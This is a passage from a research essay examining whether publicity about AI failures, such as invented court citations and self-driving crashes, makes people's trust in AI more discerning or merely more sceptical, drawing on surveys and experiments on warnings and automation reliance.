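Nikolova and Angrisani also asked about excitement, fear, perceived benefit to humanity and understanding, none of which measures how often people think the AI is wrong. Together, these four reactions accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in romance and 46% in language.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested something closer to bad news. They had 1,198 people in Britain each read three hypothetical scenarios, about tax, welfare and bail decisions. In some scenarios, human officials did the work. In others, AI did it and the text described the benefits. A third kind described those benefits but added a paragraph warning that the state would come to depend on the AI, that citizens would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

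| Scenario | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control (1–7) | View of AI use by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 | 45% want more |
| AI, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 | 23% want more |
| AI, with benefits and a warning | Below 3.21 | 5.36 to 5.43 | 66% to 71% want less |

The share of people wanting more AI fell from 45% to 23%, but trust in government rose in the same scenario, so the drop may not reflect disenchantment. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that a state which already uses AI for routine work may have largely met the demand for it.

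The warnings had a much larger effect. Each one pushed trust in government below the level for human officials, even though the same text listed the benefits. People may have overreacted, or they may have weighed the trade-off and decided that speed isn't worth losing the right to appeal. The experiment can't separate the two. It gave people no AI decision to accept or reject, and it recorded their views right after they read about the danger, when any effect would be strongest.

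Neither experiment used a report of an actual failure. The earlier study of the office assistant that installed malicious software compared a negative story with a neutral one, but like the two experiments, it measured only opinions. Evidence about behaviour has to come from surveys and from what people did after particular scandals.

### Concern levelled off while use kept growing

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives six years of answers to the question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) tracks how many Americans have used ChatGPT. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* has figures on AI use at work up to August 2026, and North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) has earlier figures.

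| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Use ChatGPT (Pew) | Use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% | 21% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% | – |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% | nearly half |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% | 53% |

Concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived, and has stayed within two points of that level since. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who use ChatGPT more than doubled. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern internationally, with a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change afterwards.

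The news covered many AI failures during those three years, yet concern stayed flat. If each failure had made the public a little more hostile, concern should have kept rising. But good news may have offset the bad, or the people most inclined to worry may all have been worried by 2023.

The flat average also hides large, opposite changes by age. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among Americans under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups lived through the same scandals, though they may have followed different news, so the scandals alone can't easily explain why one group became more worried and the other less.

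Outside the United States, whether opinion of AI improves or worsens depends on the year and the country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. A year later, that share had fallen in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) could compare. In Britain, 62% of people say AI products make them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Failures of the big chatbots make news in all these places, so local factors must explain much of the difference.

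### Worried people who use it anyway

The people who worry about AI and the people who use it might be largely different. In Pew's figures, 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI and 49% use chatbots, so the two groups could overlap by as little as 1% of adults.

Scribner (2026), in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, reports a September 2026 Morning Consult poll that asked 1,522 American adults about both their trust in AI and their use of it. Only 41% said at the start that they trusted AI, but only 28% said they never use it. If everyone who never uses AI was among the 59% who didn't say they trust it, about 31% of adults use AI without saying they trust it. The true figure is probably higher, since some non-users will trust AI.

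People can find AI useful and still dislike where it is taking the country. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing. Some people also have little choice about using AI. Gallup finds that employees are 1.7 times as likely to use AI frequently if they strongly agree that their manager supports it. And 60% of Americans read the AI summaries that search engines automatically place above their results.

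People often worry about AI working too well. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who expects AI to take her job doesn't think it is useless, and her concern could grow as AI improves. Using it at work could also convince her that the threat is real. The same share of Americans think AI will make their personal information less secure, a concern that doesn't depend on whether its answers are right.

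Politics also affects trust in AI companies. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Because the two parties moved in opposite directions, AI scandals alone probably don't explain the rise among Democrats.

Trust is related to use, though. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares countries on trust in AI and deliberate use of it at work. India and Nigeria rank highest on both, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are fairly low on both. Trust may encourage use, use may build trust, or countries with younger workforces may have more of both.

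The usage figures are even weaker evidence about calibration than the attitudes, since they don't show who checks the answers. Kemp's finding that most frequent users notice no change in mental effort is slightly more suggestive, because careful checking takes effort. But the time saved on a first draft could easily offset that effort.

### Do sceptics trust particular uses?

The Morning Consult poll mostly showed people real examples of AI doing good, 65 in total, and asked whether each made them trust AI more. The most persuasive included a Mayo Clinic tool that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis, a system that flagged suspicious bank transactions, and one at Johns Hopkins that cut deaths from sepsis by about 20%. Between 54% and 56% of people said each of the top five made them trust AI somewhat or a lot more. By the end, overall trust had risen from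 41% to 55%.

Scribner presents this as a way for AI to win over sceptics, and it does suggest that they aren't all cynics, since a cynic's trust wouldn't have risen. But their trust rose in AI as a whole, and a cancer detector's record, though good evidence about that detector, is almost no evidence about the accuracy of a chatbot's legal references. The examples were also all successes that somebody had selected. A success selected from a billion uses should barely raise a reader's opinion of AI in general, just as a failure selected that way should barely lower it. The 14-point rise may even come from the same mistake as cynicism, judging all AI by a few selected examples, but in the opposite direction.

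The effect may also be smaller than it looks. The poll had no comparison group, and respondents who had just read dozens of examples of AI doing good could guess which answer the pollsters wanted.

Other surveys are better evidence that people distinguish between uses of AI. In Stanford HAI's figures, 44% of American adults expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 24% expect one on schools. In Pew's February survey, 42% used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support. In a July Economist/YouGov poll, which Scribner cites, 72% said they don't trust AI to make ethical decisions, but only 28% said they never use it.

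These answers vary by task, as a calibrated user's would, but that doesn't show that people trust AI in the right places. Checking this would require comparing people's trust in each use with AI's actual error rate there, and several of these uses, such as emotional support, have no agreed error rate. People may also rank the uses by how much they want AI to succeed at them, since people generally want earlier cancer diagnosis but many would rather their children had human teachers.

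### After the death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and it was reported worldwide. AAA, the American motoring association, was already polling drivers on whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, so it has figures from before and after the crash.

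| AAA poll | Too afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |

The share of people reporting fear rose by ten points within weeks of the crash that killed Herzberg, and it had barely fallen ten months later. That crash alone may not explain the rise. The same figure had dropped by 15 points during 2017, so it can move that far without a widely reported death, and the reading just before the crash may have been unusually low. Some of the rise may also reflect a second crash five days later, in which a driver in California died while his Tesla was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system.

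The share of people who were afraid had fallen to 55% by 2022, then rose to 68% in early 2023. That October, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. AAA's next two polls put the share at 66% and then 61%. Fear had risen after the Tempe crash and stayed up for most of a year, but the Cruise scandal, which helped put the company out of business, had no visible effect on the national figure.

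Investigators later found that Uber's safety driver in Tempe had been watching her phone and that the company's safety procedures were inadequate. Someone who followed these findings might reasonably have come to distrust Uber's test programme more than self-driving cars in general. AAA's question covers all self-driving vehicles together, so it can't record that distinction. In 2019 AAA did ask about particular uses. It found that 53% of people were comfortable with slow shuttles like those at airports, 44% with deliveries, and 19% with a self-driving car carrying people they love, but that order would be reasonable whether or not they had heard about the Tempe crash.

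Respondents were also imagining the ride, because hardly anybody in 2018 could take one in a driverless car. Now that Waymo offers such rides, many people take them.

### Two thousand invented citations

News of court cases invented by AI was much more likely to teach people something, because the failure is easy to understand, readers can guard against it by looking up the case, and the audience reads court rulings for work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that other courts had cited the Avianca ruling between 265 and 289 times by June 2026, depending on the legal database.

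The publicity briefly spread the error. The judge attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as an exhibit, and the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added the invented decision's full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days. Only one other court has cited that decision since, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer.

When the story broke in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison guessed that it would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that guess naive while looking at *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about filings that relied on material an AI had invented. The database then had 116 entries, 20 of them from that month. By late December 2025 it had 712, about 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg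 Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal-software vendor Vaquill AI found 2,184 entries in October 2026, 1,492 of them American.

It looks as if three years of warnings achieved nothing. But the number of entries depends on three things:

entries = filings prepared with AI × share that contain an invention × share of those that a court catches and writes up

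Suppose people prepare 100,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain an invented citation, and courts catch 10% of those. That makes 200 entries. A few years later, people prepare 500,000 such filings. They are twice as careful, so only 1% contain an invented citation, but courts now catch 30% of those, which makes 1,500 entries. These hypothetical figures show that entries could multiply even while publicity was making people more careful.

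Use has certainly grown. Detection has probably improved, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. Westlaw and Lexis flag decisions that discuss invented cases, Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify the authorities they cite. Even the published decisions are hard to count. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American decisions, while Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797.

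The American entries also grew more steadily than one would guess from the worldwide total. When Pfefferkorn (2025) downloaded the database for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* on October 9, 2025, it held roughly 275 American cases. That implies about 100 new cases a month up to June 2026, and the rate was about the same from June to October. Over much the same period, the share of American employees who use AI daily rose from 12% to 16%. If AI use in court filings grew at a similar rate and courts got no worse at catching invented citations, then the number of invented citations per AI-assisted filing fell. Both conditions are assumptions, and the steady rate might only reflect how fast Charlotin and his contributors can add cases. Still, the American figures give little support to the idea that the problem is accelerating.

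About 60% of the American cases involve people who represent themselves, and they have no particular reason to follow legal news. Pfefferkorn studied 114 cases that involved lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She thinks some of these lawyers ended up in the news because they never read the stories about others. That may be true of busy lawyers who work alone, but most American law firms are small anyway. She doesn't give the share of all court filings that come from small firms, so it is hard to tell whether they are overrepresented in these cases.

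Lawyers' share of cases barely changed, from about 42% in October 2025 to about 40% the following June. It should have shrunk more if the warnings had reached lawyers and missed everyone else. But the Avianca story was already more than two years old in October 2025, and lawyers who were going to learn from it had probably done so by then. At a 40% share, roughly 600 of the 1,492 American cases would involve lawyers, or fewer than one in 2,000 of the country's approximately 1.3 million lawyers. The rest may look up every citation, never use AI, or have been lucky.

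Some of those who were caught may have learned too narrow a lesson from the news. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named the tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved Lexis's. A lawyer who concluded from the Avianca story that ChatGPT invents cases might well switch to a product made for lawyers and stop checking. Yet a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found that such products still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. We don't know whether anyone in the sample reasoned this way, but anyone who did would have been poorly calibrated because they followed the news.

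The database contains only wrong answers that somebody accepted. It leaves out the invented citations that lawyers caught before filing and the genuine ones they discarded because they no longer trusted the tool. It therefore proves that some people still rely on AI too much, but it doesn't show whether the profession has become more selective, more cynical or neither. A better test would be to pull 1,000 filings at random from each year since 2022, look up every citation, and ask the people who signed them whether they had used AI and what they had checked.

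## Do warnings sharpen judgement or spread doubt?

Court records show only the invented citations that somebody accepted. In misinformation experiments, by contrast, participants rate true and false items separately, so researchers can see whether a warning makes people doubt only the false items or everything.

### Warnings about false headlines

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 experiment in which 2,561 Americans rated the accuracy of nine political headlines on a four-point scale. Three headlines were true, such as one about Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and six were false, such as one claiming that Donald Trump had plagiarised *Bee Movie* in his inaugural speech. Some participants first saw a general warning, modelled on a Facebook message, about misleading articles and how to spot them. Some saw tags on four of the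 false headlines, marking them as disputed or rated false by fact-checkers. The table shows how much each measure alone changed the average rating.

| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones, so it made people slightly warier but no more discerning. The tags worked better. 29% of people thought an untagged false headline was somewhat or very accurate, compared with 19% when it was tagged "Disputed" and 16% when it was tagged "Rated false".

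But a tag supplies the answer, so people can use it without judging the headline themselves. The tags did not measurably help people spot the two untagged false headlines. Similarly, news of an AI failure would not help readers judge other AI output if they learned only that six particular court cases don't exist.

The general warning also did less harm among people who saw "Rated false" tags, barely changing their belief in true headlines (−0.12 + 0.14 = +0.02). Perhaps they assumed that fact-checkers had already flagged the false ones. But this is one result among many and may be due to chance.

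### News coverage of misinformation

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested something closer to a news story. They showed mock Facebook posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who then rated several true and false claims. The table shows the American results relative to a control group, with a dash where there was no significant effect.

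| Posts | Belief in false claims | Doubt about true claims | Telling true from false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stressed who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | Better |
| Fact-check that stressed the claim itself | −0.37 | – | Better |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | +0.10 | – |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | – |
| The same, noting that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 | – |

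The news coverage of misinformation is the best parallel to a publicized AI failure. It lowered Americans' belief in false and true claims by about the same amount, and it left Poles worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Telling readers that misinformation is not widespread didn't prevent the extra doubt about true claims. Hoes and colleagues suggest that an actual number might have worked better than this vague reassurance. A story about an AI inventing a court case might then do less harm if it included how often AI makes such errors.

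In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a significant effect. In the United States, all the effects had disappeared by a follow-up survey a week later. A single story may therefore do little lasting good or harm, but people who see a new one every week might never return to their earlier level of trust.

### Why some tips work

Some advice on spotting false news makes people more discerning. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that tips closely modelled on Facebook's improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5%. The tips lowered belief in both kinds of headline, but lowered it more for false ones, and the improvement was still measurable several weeks later. They also helped a highly educated online sample in India, but not people in a largely rural area in the north of the country.

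Clayton and colleagues also based their warning on Facebook's advice, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain why it failed. A more likely reason is that Facebook advises readers to look into the source, which participants couldn't do because Clayton and colleagues had removed the sources from their headlines.

Hoes and colleagues' result for fake-news tips may not conflict with Guess's. In the American sample, the tips reduced belief in false claims without clearly increasing doubt about true ones, which is what successful advice should do. With fewer than 300 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in discernment.

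### Does doubt about the news spread to AI?

People who lose faith in newspapers might turn to AI for their news, or they might trust AI less too. In *It's All Fake News!*, Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025) had 637 Americans each read a short story about a fictional town. In most versions, traditional or social media had reported on a health crisis there, either accurately, wrongly by mistake, or wrongly on purpose. A control group read about the town's harvest festival. Everyone then said how often they intended to get news from AI in a typical week, from 1 (never) to 7 (six or seven days).

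| Story | Traditional media | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 2.57 | 2.72 |
| Mistaken reports | 2.65 | 2.49 |
| Deliberately false reports | 2.75 | 2.97 |

The control group averaged 3.11. Three of the four groups that read about false reports scored significantly lower. The exception was the group that read about deliberate falsehoods on social media. Rasul and colleagues had expected doubts about traditional news to push people towards AI, and they interpret the opposite result as "contagious cynicism".

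However, people who read that traditional media had reported accurately were no keener on AI news than those who read about false reports. A story about good journalism shouldn't make anyone cynical, so something other than cynicism may explain the result, such as reading about a health crisis instead of a festival. The experiment also measured only intentions, so it could not show whether people became better at recognising false AI news.

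### Warnings about AI's answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) directly tested a warning about a chatbot's answers. They had GPT-3.5 write a genuine, a slightly false and a very false answer to each of 54 questions. If the right answer was "white", for example, the slightly false answer was "pale violet hue" and the very false one was neon green. Each of 419 participants rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw a note with every answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information.

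| Answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Very false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning widened the gap between ratings of genuine and false answers without lowering ratings of the genuine ones, so people became a little more discerning. Even with the warning, they recognised only 32% of the slightly false answers as inaccurate, up from 25%. They were no less likely to "like" or share false answers.

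This general warning may have worked because the false answers contained visible clues. The researchers had asked for exaggerations and fabrications, which people could notice once they had a reason to look. An invented court case written like a real one contains no such clue. Nahar and colleagues also note that their participants may have been better than most people at telling true from false, and that motivation does not help without ability or prior knowledge.

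A second experiment found no such benefit. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes into two types. The advice was right 90% of the time, except in the middle of the session, when its accuracy fell to 45%. Before the session, the researchers told half the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

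Peters and Scharlau calculated d′, a measure of sensitivity, for how well people classified the images with and without advice. This d′ doesn't directly measure how well they told right advice from wrong. The table shows how much the advice changed each group's d′. An ideal user would gain from right advice and lose nothing from wrong advice.

| Advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
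|---|---|---|
| All | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The overall difference between the groups is too small to support Peters and Scharlau's conclusion that the sceptical instruction made performance worse. The clearest result is that participants given the sceptical instruction gained less from correct advice. They may also have lost less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups accepted the advice about equally often, so the instruction can't have changed their behaviour much.

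One reason may be that the neutral group had also heard that the AI could make mistakes, so the experiment compared a stronger warning with a weaker one. Participants also heard the instruction only once, whereas Nahar and colleagues repeated theirs with every answer. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Kıyak and colleagues, for example, found that the label "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information looked more promising. When Cabrera and colleagues described where an AI tended to fail, people in three domains got better at catching its errors and relying on it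 appropriately.

A general warning can still have a large effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Their attitudes changed about half as much when they received a short warning that chatbots may have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning did not significantly lower their trust in AI.

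But all the chatbots were trying to persuade, so we don't know whether people would have resisted a balanced one just as much. People's steady trust ratings don't answer this, since trust and reliance can change separately. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for worked no better than the general warning. That makes sense, because the whole conversation had one purpose, so people had little to be selective about.

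### What a specific warning adds

Someone who reads a general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't learn which answers are wrong. Unless the warning prompts her to check answers or use what she already knows, it can only make her more reluctant to accept any of them, which raises her criterion without changing her sensitivity.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives an example of such a shift, although it compared ways of presenting AI advice rather than warnings. People followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice with one design, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. By the formulas used earlier, d′ was about 0.31 and 0.38, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong with both designs. The main difference was that they were more willing to follow advice with the second design.

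A specific warning can raise a user's sensitivity even if she can't judge individual answers any better. The user in the earlier example receives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and accepts 95% of the right and 80% of the wrong. Suppose 100 of the answers are references, and half of those are invented. After reading about the Avianca case, she stops accepting references. She now accepts about 90% of all right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which raises her d′ from 0.80 to about 1.5.

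A specific warning sharpens judgement only if it is accurate. Suppose the company has since improved the chatbot, and its references are now wrong only 10% of the time, like its other answers. If she still rejects every reference, she accepts 85.5% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones, and her d′ falls to about 0.5, lower than if she had never read the story. An outdated specific warning can therefore harm judgement more than a vague one that only raises the criterion.

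### When general doubt pays

General doubt can still be worthwhile if enough of the answers are wrong. The cynical user from the first section came to accept fewer right answers (80%, down from 95%) and fewer wrong ones (52%, down from 80%). The table shows what the same change would do for 1,000 answers from systems of different accuracy.

| Share of answers that are right | Extra right answers rejected | Extra wrong answers caught |
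|---|---|---|
| 90% | 135 | 28 |
| 75% | 113 | 70 |
| 50% | 75 | 140 |
| 33% | 50 | 187 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, his doubt helps only when fewer than about 65% of the answers are right. That threshold depends on how his acceptance rates change. For the two designs in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the more cautious pattern would be better only if fewer than about 47% of the advice were right. In the experiment, 75% of the advice was right, so people who followed it more often made more correct decisions.

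The Clayton and Nahar experiments both used two false items for every true one, as in the last row. Participants could therefore have improved their overall score just by doubting everything more. Outside the laboratory, most news and most chatbot answers are right, so the same doubt would usually do more harm than good.

A good overall score doesn't prove good judgement either. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can do well with an accurate system just by following its advice. Someone who accepts all 1,000 answers in our example makes the right choice 900 times. The selective user from the first section rejects 60 wrong answers that this person accepts, but she accepts only 837 of the right ones, so she makes the right choice 897 times.

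### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows whether real news of AI failures makes people more selective. A direct test would randomly assign people to read real failure stories or unrelated news, then measure how often they accept an AI's right and wrong answers. I found no such experiment in searches of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, or among the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list. Psychology or communication journals may contain one.

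A fairly cheap experiment could test this. One group would read about the Avianca case, a second would read a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and a third would read unrelated news. Everyone would then answer questions with the help of a chatbot that gets some references and some other facts wrong. If the Avianca readers had learned where to check, they would accept fewer invented references but about as many genuine ones.

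Researchers would need about 290 wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of wrong answers people accept. If each person saw four, that would take about 73 people per group, or somewhat more because responses from the same person tend to be similar. Researchers should also test everyone again at least a week later, since the effects Hoes and colleagues found had disappeared by then.

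## Which ways of explaining a failure make reliance more selective?

Researchers have tried several ways of telling people about a system's errors, from explaining the cause to publishing an accuracy figure. Some make reliance more selective, while others only raise or lower trust.

### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was hiding in each. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

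The explanation seems to have reassured users. It would make the cynical user from the first section as willing to accept answers as he was before the news, but no better at judging them. That helps if the system is mostly right and does harm if it isn't.

Explaining a failure probably makes reliance more selective only if the explanation helps people predict the next error. An office worker who learns that her chatbot composes references instead of looking them up knows to check answers that contain references. If she learns only that chatbots predict likely words, she may find the mistake more forgivable, but the explanation doesn't help her decide which answers to check because it applies equally to all of them.

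### Practising on failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people learn more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft's life support system with the help of a diagnostic aid. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half the students, but for the other half it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults.

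In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth and last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone helped little, like the general warnings in the previous section. But after one missed alarm during the test, the group that had only heard the warning did almost as well as the other group. People who read about an AI failure are more like the warning-only group before that first missed alarm.

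Training on missed alarms made almost no difference to whether participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and about 74% of all participants did. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues cite found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely when no alarm was showing.

People therefore learned to distrust the function that had failed and not the whole aid. Keller and Rice's drone operators, by contrast, tended to judge two aids as a unit. This may be because their aids did the same job for two gauges, whereas raising an alarm and making a diagnosis are different jobs. If so, a user who reads about AI-invented court cases may learn to check cases but not to check whether a summary has left something out.

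Checking didn't always help either. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it, but about a fifth of those who followed it had checked every reading they needed to prove it wrong. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to depend on an aid's advice or silence instead of checking for oneself. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that training can reduce one form of it, at least for a while.

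The study analyzed only 23 people, so the 18% in the table is just two people. It didn't report whether training made anyone reject correct diagnoses. The known drawback is extra effort, since the trained group made about a third more checks while nothing seemed to be wrong.

### Describing the limits in advance

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front, but its sensors can't handle every situation. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) notes that users are unaware of some or all of these limits, and that many trust the system too much.

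*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis, tested how learning the limits of a cruise control system beforehand affects drivers. Three groups of 17 people used the same system to drive the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. One group read an accurate description of the system, another read a description that left out its problems, and the third read one that included extra problems that never occurred.

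Trust grew steadily among drivers who had read the accurate description, even though they met the same problems as everyone else. It also grew among those who had read about imaginary problems, though it started lower. Trust fell from drive to drive among those who had read the flattering description, and it did not recover.

The thesis also measured behaviour through a visual side task that participants did while driving. A driver who expects trouble should spend less time on it. Drivers with the accurate description spent less time on the task when a situation arose that the cruise control might not handle. This is selective reliance, because they watched the road more closely when the system was more likely to fail.

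Drivers with the flattering description cut back on the side task only after a problem had surprised them, but on later drives they cut back in similar situations. Their behaviour had become more selective while their trust was still falling. Anyone who only surveyed these drivers would have seen signs of growing disillusionment, and would have needed a record of the side task to see that they were learning.

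Advance notice of a problem loses its effect if users never encounter the problem. Drivers who had read about imaginary problems were already less watchful for them on the second drive. That was harmless because the problems didn't exist, but people forget real limits too. In a second study, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with cruise control ten times over two months. They tended to forget the limits they never ran into. The thesis recommends periodic reminders.

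It also argues that too much information about possible problems does no lasting damage to trust. That may not be true of chatbots. The drivers had agreed to complete three drives, so the over-warned group learned that the cruise control was better than described. But someone who reads an exaggerated account of a chatbot's faults may never try it.

*Understanding Adaptive Cruise Control* suggests that understanding a system's limits helps in an emergency. Drivers in a simulator who understood the system well responded earlier when it failed to detect an object ahead. But the study grouped drivers by what they already knew, so the well-informed ones may have just been more careful.

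### Giving an accuracy figure

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested what happens when people learn how often an AI is right. They used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to any of them. A right answer gave them a chance of a $3 bonus.

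The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. Half the participants learned how many it got right before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Without the figure | With the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | People did worse than on their own | The harm disappeared |
| 40% | No significant change | No improvement |
| 60% | People did better than on their own | About the same benefit |

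Seeing the figure made people rely less on the worst AI but not on the best one, even though 60% may not sound impressive. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to people having expected too much of the two weaker AIs, which the figure corrected, while the best AI was about as good as they had assumed.

Such a figure can make people more selective between systems but not within one. Suppose someone asks two chatbots 100 questions each. The first is right 60% of the time and the second 20%, and she accepts 60% of the answers from both, so her d′ is zero. She then learns the two accuracy figures and accepts only 20% of the second chatbot's answers, while still accepting 60% of the first's. She now accepts 50% of all right answers and 33% of all wrong ones, which raises her d′ to 0.43, although she still can't tell which of either chatbot's answers are wrong. The same reasoning applies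 to one chatbot if its maker gives separate figures for each kind of task.

The experiment gave people an unusually relevant figure, because it described the same five transcripts they were working on. A company's published figure comes from other people's questions or from a benchmark, so users have to guess how well it applies to their own questions.

### Revealing that an AI is overconfident

An AI can also attach a confidence score to each answer. In theory this is more useful than an overall figure, because it can distinguish one answer from another. But the scores may be too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether telling people this helps.

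Participants looked at photos and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence score and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photos without any feedback. In the second, another 126 read a notice saying whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned after each practice photo whether they had been right, and at the end of practice how accurate the AI had been. Everyone then judged 30 more photos without feedback.

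The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong, and how much the AI's help improved their accuracy. The figure before each arrow comes from the first experiment, and the figure after it comes from the second.

| AI's average confidence | Switched to right answers | Switched to wrong answers | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 17% → 20% | 30% → 32% | 6.5 → 7.0 |
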